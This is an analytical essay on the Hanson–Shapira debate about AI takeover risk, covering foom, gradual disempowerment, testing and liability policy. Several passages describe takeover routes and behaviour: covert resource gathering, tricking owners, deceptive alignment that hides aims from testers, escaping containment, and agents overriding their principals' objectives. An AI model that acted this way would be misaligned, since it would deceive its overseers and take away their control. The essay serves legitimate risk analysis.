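Kulveit and colleagues have found a gap in Hanson's case. A tenant can escape a bad landlord only as long as another landlord wants the rent. If people have nothing to offer except what they already own, competition protects them only through property rights, which depend on whoever has the power to enforce them. Kulveit and colleagues reason from analogies such as the oil states, and nobody has yet observed an economy that could do without human labour.

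### Would human descendants be any better?

Hanson accepts much of this picture and asks why AI makes it worse. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, written in May 2023 after discussing AI risk with people on many sides, he observes that each human generation becomes richer and more capable than the last and displaces it. Even without AI, descendants might hold values their ancestors would hate, and might even deceive their elders and then rob or kill them in a revolution.

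Hanson thinks human values have changed enormously, with only a modest influence from reasoning, and will change faster in the future. He expects early AIs to share many human values and habits because developers will build them to fit into human jobs. AI values would then drift along with human ones, and more independently once AIs dominate the economy. Apart from these predictions, he sees no strong reason to prefer biological descendants to artificial ones. He compares creating AI to settling space, where the settlers' descendants would also come to differ from people on Earth.

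You can accept Hanson's prediction about humans and still reject his judgement. Carlsmith thinks Hanson has noticed something important and uncomfortable about human drift, though he finds the step from "trained to fit the economy" to "has human-like values" too quick. But he says that if future humans would build a world that is worthless by our standards, anyone who cares about the future has a reason to exert more control over both humans and AIs. Hanson answers that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values for us. Carlsmith replies that almost any creature is glad of the process that produced it, even a hypothetical one that wants to maximise suffering. He would rather ask whether the Greeks would be glad if they thought it over. Perhaps someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, but Hanson can't rely on this because he denies that people's values changed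 mainly through such reasoning.

Hanson also thinks the best single explanation of who fears AI is how strongly people side with humans against AIs, much as some side with their own nation or race. As evidence, he notes that those most partial to humans also tend to expect AIs to be selfish, deceptive and good at coordinating a revolt. He finds this hard to explain without partiality.

Someone who thinks AIs are likely to kill people has an obvious reason to side with people, and a single theory of how AI works could produce all of these expectations. Hanson himself says the causation runs both ways. Carlsmith adds that Yudkowsky and others like him are generally willing to care about AIs' welfare and don't mind that AIs are made of silicon. Someone who is biased can still be right about the danger.

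More recently, Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that he had become a bit more optimistic about solving cultural drift, if human-level AI or ems arrive before our civilisation falls. Capitalism would then select for AI cultures that adapt well. One reader asked why anybody would want this, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out.

### The case for waiting

Hanson thinks early work on controlling AI is mostly wasted, whatever the risk. In his 2023 post, he argues that people in 1500 could have done little to work out how to control twentieth-century organisations and weapons. In *Foom update*, Hanson (2022) had made the same point about the year 1000, using cars and international courts as examples. In his interview with AI Impacts, he imagined asking medieval scholars to found an academic field to study nuclear war, and said that you want to build up a field just before you need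 it. Until then, he would work on controlling existing organisations better, for instance with decision markets, in which people bet on the results of a proposed decision.

Hanson made an exception for foom. He agreed that if a sudden takeover were likely and nobody could tell when it would come, working early would be the only chance. The argument for waiting therefore can't count as independent evidence against foom.

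Shapira accepts that people in 1500 couldn't have prepared, and that control is still complicated. But nobody in 1500 was about to face something smarter than a hundred copies of the mathematician John von Neumann thinking a hundred times faster. People then didn't expect it within a decade or two, or think that failing to control it would probably mean extinction. These differences show why waiting could be disastrous, but not that early work would succeed, since a scholar in 1500 who had been warned of all this would still have had no idea what to build.

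The short timescale is a bigger problem for Hanson's analogy, because the details he wants to wait for are arriving much sooner than he expected in 2019. By 2023, according to an abstract posted under *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Steve Phelps and Rebecca Ranson had found that agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies the economics and law of agency to AI agents that companies now use as assistants and virtual coworkers. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) does the same for teams in which one AI delegates tasks to others that may have goals of their own. This is research on concrete systems, which is what Hanson recommended waiting for, so by his own rule it is time to build the field.

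Hanson also argues against slowing AI down because he has seen vague fears stop other promising technologies. He says regulations inspired by nuclear nightmares have for seventy years prevented nuclear power from realising most of its potential. The nuclear case is a good warning in one respect, because fear held back reactors while states went on building warheads. But a commenter on *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis* denied that nuclear weapons are a success story for dealing with problems as they arise, arguing that the world has avoided disaster partly by luck. Hanson also has the broader impression that excessive regulation is slowing progress worldwide, but he gives no figures for it.

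A slowdown would also need someone to enforce it. In *What are reasonable AI fears?* Hanson says that stopping change, or allowing only widely approved changes, would require central powers strong enough to control change worldwide. This is a serious drawback, and Kulveit and colleagues have a similar concern about giving states more power over culture to protect people from AI. Some of those who would have to obey such rules still want the government involved. In 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark reported in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees had asked the United States to help them pace AI progress.

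### Is the worry a Pascal's wager?

Hanson complains that worriers often reason like Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God. On this reasoning, any tiny risk of extinction could justify large cuts in AI progress. Shapira denies that he or most people who share his views rely on tiny risks. He recalls a survey in which over a third of people working in AI gave at least a 5% chance of an existential disaster. In the two men's 2024 debate, *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira put his own estimate at around 50% and Hanson's at under 1%.

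Even sceptical estimates of the risk aren't tiny enough to be Pascalian. *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* quotes a study in which the median AI expert gave a 3.9% chance that AI would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predicting events, gave 0.38%. With eight billion people alive, a 0.38% chance means an expected loss of about 30 million lives, and governments spend a lot to prevent much smaller disasters. But Hanson also objects that the wager treats delay as nearly harmless, as if the same progress would come later, and the percentages Shapira quotes don't address that objection.

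### Policies Hanson would accept

Hanson is willing to support cheap policies that make sense whether the risk is high or low. One would require developers to train AI inside secure operating systems. He has worked out two others in more detail.

In *Foom Liability* he proposes to make AI owners pay for harm even if they were careful, as the law already does for people who use dynamite or keep pet tigers. Nobody can sue after extinction, so the penalties apply to near misses, such as an AI that tries to escape its owners' control and fails. Damages would be

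D = (M + H) × Fᴺ

where H is the harm to the victims and policymakers choose M (above zero) and F (above one). N counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs include self-improvement, intentional deception, negligent monitoring and theft. Suppose, for illustration, that M is $1 million, H is $10 million and F is 2. With four signs the owner owes $176 million, and with all eight about $2.8 billion. Owners would have to carry insurance to show that they could pay.

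Yudkowsky commented that if the whole world enforced this, "I could see it actually helping". That would require some of the worldwide coordination that Hanson dislikes in a slowdown. A LessWrong member, in a post also called *Foom Liability*, at first saw the idea as close to a total ban on advanced AI, but came to prefer it to any likely pause. The post suggests requiring the most ambitious labs to carry $10–100 billion of insurance, because insurers have better reasons than politicians to study the risks carefully. The scheme depends on near misses being common, because if the first serious failure is also the last, owners get no warning and no one collects damages.

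The other proposal, *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, covers sudden mass unemployment. Someone splits each unit of a global fund of shares, bonds and property into two claims. One pays out if machines take most jobs by a certain date, and the other if they don't. Workers buy the first and investors buy the second. The prices also give the public a rough estimate of the risk, which would be about 3% if a $100 unit split into claims worth $3 and $97. Hanson calculates that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1% yearly risk would cost about $300 a year.

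This would give workers some of the capital they'd need in an economy that no longer paid them wages. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that an insured worker would still suffer if mass unemployment changed society for the worse, and Hanson replied that society would suffer less if more people had insurance. Hanson suggested that the insurance pay out if labour force participation fell from above 35% to below 10% in under ten years, so workers would get nothing if the same fall took fifteen.

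## The conditions for one AI to take over suddenly

Hanson's faith in competition depends on each AI venture staying small compared with the rest of the world. Foom would violate that condition, and he doesn't claim that competition would protect anyone from it. In his April 2023 essay on reasonable AI fears, he put the probability of foom at much less than one percent, because it would require several things that are each rare in the history of technology.

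### An innovation that nobody else gets

Foom needs *lumpy innovation*, progress that comes in a few large jumps rather than many small steps. Hanson argues that very lumpy advances are rare, as are techniques that improve a broad range of abilities and powerful techniques that one project keeps secret for long. He expects a technique with all three features to be rarer still. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the first two features go together, since an AI that was good at improving itself would make fast progress. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why the technique would stay secret.

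Shapira thinks secrecy hardly matters. He replies in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* that a superintelligence could create its own super-productive economy from scratch, whatever the human economy looked like. Hanson's factory figures give a rough idea of how long this would take with ordinary automation. A project that starts with a thousandth of the world's capital needs ten doublings to catch up. If it reinvests everything, each doubling takes nine weeks, so catching up takes about 21 months. Other people would notice an industrial complex growing that fast.

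A sudden takeover therefore needs either much better technology than automated factories, or theft and manipulation. Commenters under Shapira's post suggested both. One thought a very good reasoner could learn from a tiny amount of data how to engineer almost anything out of atoms. Another expected an AI to rent out its services covertly until it had savings, or to trick its owners into giving it resources. A sceptic answered that the AI would still need people to build its factories, and those people would probably realise what was going on. The commenters disagree about how far thinking can replace experiments and equipment, a question Hanson's growth record can't settle.

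One commenter expected the AI market to resemble those for operating systems and web browsers, where three to five products dominate, perhaps with one company holding 40% or even 80% of the market. That would weaken the competition Hanson's argument relies on, but a dominant supplier that still has rivals and customers is very different from foom.

### Culture or intelligence?

When Hanson and Shapira debated in July 2024, they disagreed about whether there is a single ability that a potent innovation could improve. Shapira thinks there is one, which he calls optimisation power, the ability to find actions that bring about a chosen outcome. He expects it to rise far beyond the human level inside one machine. Hanson asked why this wasn't just a summary of everything people can do. He pointed out that making transport twice as good doesn't make the world economy twice as good, or make it much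 easier to improve transport again.

Hanson thinks humanity's superpower is culture, the ability to watch what others do, work out which parts are worth copying, and copy them. Shapira called culture "multiple brains passing notes" and doubted that apes who copied each other better would ever produce a physicist.

Hanson also said that in every era so far, growth depended more on spreading innovations than on inventing them. Shapira thought this helped his own case, because one part of a giant AI could pass an idea to another in under a millisecond. But this would speed up the spread of only the machine's own ideas, and at first the rest of the world would be producing far more. Shapira also expects the machine to invent vastly faster, but he needed to establish that claim.

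### Coordination, tools and agents

Hanson says a system that suddenly outgrew the world would need to be extremely good at managing its own enormous internal coordination problems. Shapira simply expects a superintelligence to manage them. A LessWrong commenter gave a better reason to expect this. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the connections in a network to improve its score on one objective. No firm can adjust its staff this way. The commenter suspected that Microsoft would be far more powerful if its chief executive could link the share price directly to changes in every employee's brain.

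This deals with conflicts of interest, which are a large part of what makes firms hard to run, but other difficulties remain. A system as big as the world economy would presumably run as a huge number of copies that did different work and knew different things. Those copies would still have to make plans and tell each other what they had learned.

Hanson says a sudden takeover also requires the system to be an agent rather than a tool. Shapira thinks any superintelligent tool would contain a part that works like an agent, so a small modification would turn the whole tool into one. Another LessWrong commenter argued that a tool creates an agent within itself as soon as someone asks it to predict what an agent would do. Someone replied that this was far too confident a claim about tools in general, but accepted that it could easily happen in language models.

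In March 2023, Hanson could fairly say that chatbots were especially unlike the systems people feared. That is much harder to say now, because developers have deliberately turned chatbots into agents for customers who want AI that can finish a job. However, carrying out a user's plans is still different from having hidden plans of its own, even for an agent.

In the debate, Shapira described a disaster that needs very little agency at the start. Someone asks an AI how to make more money, receives a script and presses Enter, and the script has enormous effects that nobody intended or can stop. Hanson compared the AI to a consultant who sometimes gives bad advice, and said that everyone else would have AIs protecting them. Shapira's scenario requires that one AI to be far ahead of all the others.

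### Multiplying the conditions

Hanson gave Shapira a list of seven things that must all happen:

1. A weak system rapidly improves itself by many orders of magnitude.
2. People fail to monitor and stop it.
3. It improves across a broad range of abilities.
4. It has goals and plans and acts on them.
5. It doesn't obey its creators.
6. Its values have changed from those of its creators.
7. No other AI notices its bid for power and opposes it.

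This calculation assumes that each of the seven conditions has an even chance of being true and that they are independent, so learning that one is true doesn't change the probability of the others. The probability that all seven are true is then 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%, which is how Hanson gets an estimate below 1%.

If the conditions aren't independent, you have to estimate each one's probability given the ones before it. Suppose the first still has an even chance, but each of the other six is 90% likely once the earlier ones hold. The chance of all seven is then 0.5 × 0.9⁶, or about 27%. Two people can therefore agree on the chance of rapid self-improvement and still differ by a factor of 34 on the chance of takeover. To reach Shapira's estimate of 50% by this route alone, each condition would have to be about 91% likely given those before it.

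Some of the conditions clearly depend on each other. An agent that acts on values its creators don't share has an obvious reason to disobey them, so the fifth condition adds little to the fourth and sixth. Whether other AIs can stop the agent depends on how far it has already improved. If each condition had even odds, the combined probability would therefore be well over 0.8%. To stay below 1%, Hanson must think at least some of the conditions are much less likely than even.

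Hanson accepted that a common cause would change the calculation, and asked Shapira to name it. Shapira proposed the huge increase in intelligence. If a system has improved by orders of magnitude and its goals conflict with ours, he said, monitoring has probably failed somewhere along the way. Hanson had already answered this in 2023, in the comments under *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*. An AI is superintelligent only after it fooms, he wrote, so its superintelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice and control its early growth.

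This is Hanson's best reply in the exchange, because it separates early monitoring from late monitoring. Another commenter answered that early monitoring could fail even if the AI did nothing to undermine it. Developers had no good way to measure dangerous abilities and nothing like a circuit breaker to stop a training run, and they might not build one because most of their staff didn't expect a sudden jump. But developers can correct these ordinary failings, whereas nobody could do much about a superintelligence that was already outwitting them.

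Shapira also called the multiplication a trick, since you could equally list everything that must go right for people to be safe, such as excellent security at AI companies and regulators who step in at the right moments. The two lists differ because foom requires all of Hanson's conditions, whereas people can be safe without every safeguard working.

A more serious problem is that Hanson's calculation covers only one route to disaster. A commenter under *linkpost robin hanson why not wait on ai risk* pointed out that Paul Christiano and many others worry about AI coups without expecting lumpy progress, and that Hanson should say which of their premises he rejects. Shapira says that a takeover lasting years or decades would be fast enough for his purposes. One of Hanson's readers sketched how this might happen without the first condition: people gradually hand power to AIs that only pretend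 to share their aims, and discover the pretence too late.

### Would testing catch it?

Hanson thinks a transition of about a decade would leave plenty of time for the standard testing of big computer systems to reveal misaligned aims. The transition could be shorter, since the same growth record would also allow one of a few months. But he also thinks the change in aims would be hard to miss. In the foom story, an AI that tested well beforehand ends up "nearly maximally non-aligned", which he explains as orthogonal, or at right angles, in a space with many dimensions.

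If you represent aims as directions in a space with n dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 1/√n. With 10,000 dimensions that is about 0.01, so the two aims would have almost nothing in common. An AI whose aims had drifted at random would be indifferent to people rather than hostile, but it might still kill them to take the resources they use. Hanson thinks it quite unlikely that owners who heavily tested and monitored a very profitable AI would overlook such a radical change.

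A commenter on Shapira's post doubted that standard testing is as good as this. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library that most of the internet used, went undetected for about two years. Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging program, lasted about seven years and through 14 versions. Another commenter added that only one or two people had maintained the encryption library. Developers of aircraft and medical software test much more rigorously, but engineers can't easily apply many of their methods to a neural network.

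It was apparently Hanson who answered that nearly every business tracks its revenue in great detail and would soon investigate if many customers left. On Hanson's own blog, a reader argued that AI would be harder to debug than ordinary software. Apparently it was Hanson again who replied that alignment isn't best thought of as fixing bugs, and that the main thing is to test the system's behaviour in the contexts that matter to you and adjust it when you see big deviations.

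That is a sensible way to deal with an AI that behaves badly by accident, but not with *deceptive alignment*, in which an AI behaves well under testing because it is hiding different aims. Such an AI has no reason to upset customers before it can win. A reader of Hanson's blog raised this problem using the example of mesa-optimisers, systems that develop goals of their own during training. The reader wrote that Hanson must believe either that these are unlikely to arise and deceive people or that testers will easily spot them. Hanson had told someone who raised similar concepts that he thought he understood them, but that he was being asked to prove it in public even where they weren't directly relevant to his argument. They are relevant here because his post includes hidden intentions among the requirements for foom but offers no test that would reveal them.

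The worry has become less hypothetical since then, because researchers have found models that conceal aims from their testers, though mostly in situations designed to bring this out. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gives a reason to expect some warning. Developers replace their models often, so a misaligned AI that waits for the perfect moment will probably be replaced before it comes. It might do better to act early, even with little chance of success. Alexander gives a 50% chance that, before people lose the ability to stop AI, there will be a "warning shot", an AI disaster or near-disaster as frightening as the attacks of 11 September 2001 or Covid in March 2020.

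A smaller incident would give some support to both sides. Suppose a research model got onto the internet without permission, and its developer noticed, paused training and tightened the containment. Hanson expects owners to respond this way when they see a concrete problem. But the containment would already have failed once, and the developer would have been responding to a visible event, which a deceptive model waiting for a better opportunity wouldn't provide.

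Hanson told Shapira that he would also watch for a clear rise in the rate at which AI automates jobs. Shapira compared this to tigers noticing the industrial revolution, when they have only a few decades left and need hundreds of thousands of years to evolve a response. Hanson answered that animals had no institutions to watch for threats and coordinate against them. That is fair, but institutions also have to watch the right figures, and Alexander's median estimates suggest that job automation may be the wrong one. He expects AI to surpass the top human geniuses in most fields about four years after it can do 90% of knowledge work, but to take about ten years from that point to do even half of that work in practice.

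### AI research by AI

Hanson noted in 2023 that a system would have to be very good at AI research even to attempt foom. AI agents now have some of the skills this requires. Alexander writes in *My AI Opinions* that AI companies have made machine-learning research one of their major training goals.

If they succeed, they will have recursive self-improvement inside one company, which Yudkowsky expected and Hanson thought unlikely to matter much. But partial success has a limited effect. If AI did half of a laboratory's work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the laboratory would work only twice as fast. If AI did 90% of the work, the laboratory would be ten times as fast. For explosive growth, AI would have to do nearly all of the work, including the parts it is worst at, and have enough computing power to test its ideas. Alexander points out that nobody knows how research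 progresses when there is far more talent than computing power.

Some forecasters think this is close. In "AI 2027", a scenario the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI takes over AI research at one leading company in 2027. Alexander, who worked on it, at the time put the chance of things going that fast at only about 20%. If the scenario is even roughly right, Hanson's first condition is far more likely than he thought in 2023, when he expected human-level AI to take more than a century.

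The evidence on rivals favours Hanson. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, which anyone could download and run. The best open-weight models are still only some months behind the leading public models.

A lead of a few months is tiny compared with what foom requires if progress continues at today's speed. But if AI made one laboratory's research ten times faster, the laboratory would make thirty months of progress at the old rate in three months. Rivals that remained only three months behind could therefore fall much further behind in ability. They would catch up only if they soon automated their own research or if the methods leaked. A commenter on Shapira's post feared that employees who got impatient with safety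 work would take a new architecture to a less careful company. Such a leak would be bad for safety, but it would also make it harder for one project to keep the innovation to itself.

### Yudkowsky's book and a middle estimate

Yudkowsky restated his case in 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. According to Asterisk's review, *More Was Possible*, roughly the first two-thirds of the book tell the story that he and others developed in writing mostly between 2005 and 2008. In that story, foom warps whatever values people try to give an AI until they are unrecognisable, and keeping humans alive isn't the most efficient way to achieve the goals it ends up with. In another review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) regards important parts of the argument as unresolved. Hanson's 2023 objections also apply to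 this version, since it still relies on an explosive rise in an AI's power and a radical change in its aims.

Alexander's estimates in *My AI Opinions* fall between the two camps. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs humans could no longer stop would want to eliminate humanity, given how much effort companies currently put into safety. He would raise this to 50% if companies did only what normal commercial incentives encouraged. He is hopeful partly because language models seem surprisingly friendly and don't seem to plot. He also cites experiments in which training a model to be worse in one respect made it worse in many others. This suggests that good and bad behaviour are linked inside a model, so training it to be good in some ways may improve the rest. If so, its aims are less likely to drift in a random direction, as they do in the foom story.

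He says he is unsure about self-improvement, which he thinks could fizzle out for lack of computing power or "go vertical". He mostly defers to the AI Futures Project's later timelines rather than the shorter ones in "AI 2027", and he gives even odds that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge work by 2034. His 20% isn't an estimate of foom in Hanson's sense. In the future he considers most likely, AI that can do most knowledge work arrives in 2031 and takes over more than half of jobs by the late 2030s. Superintelligence then appears in the laboratories and spreads very quickly to everyone else.
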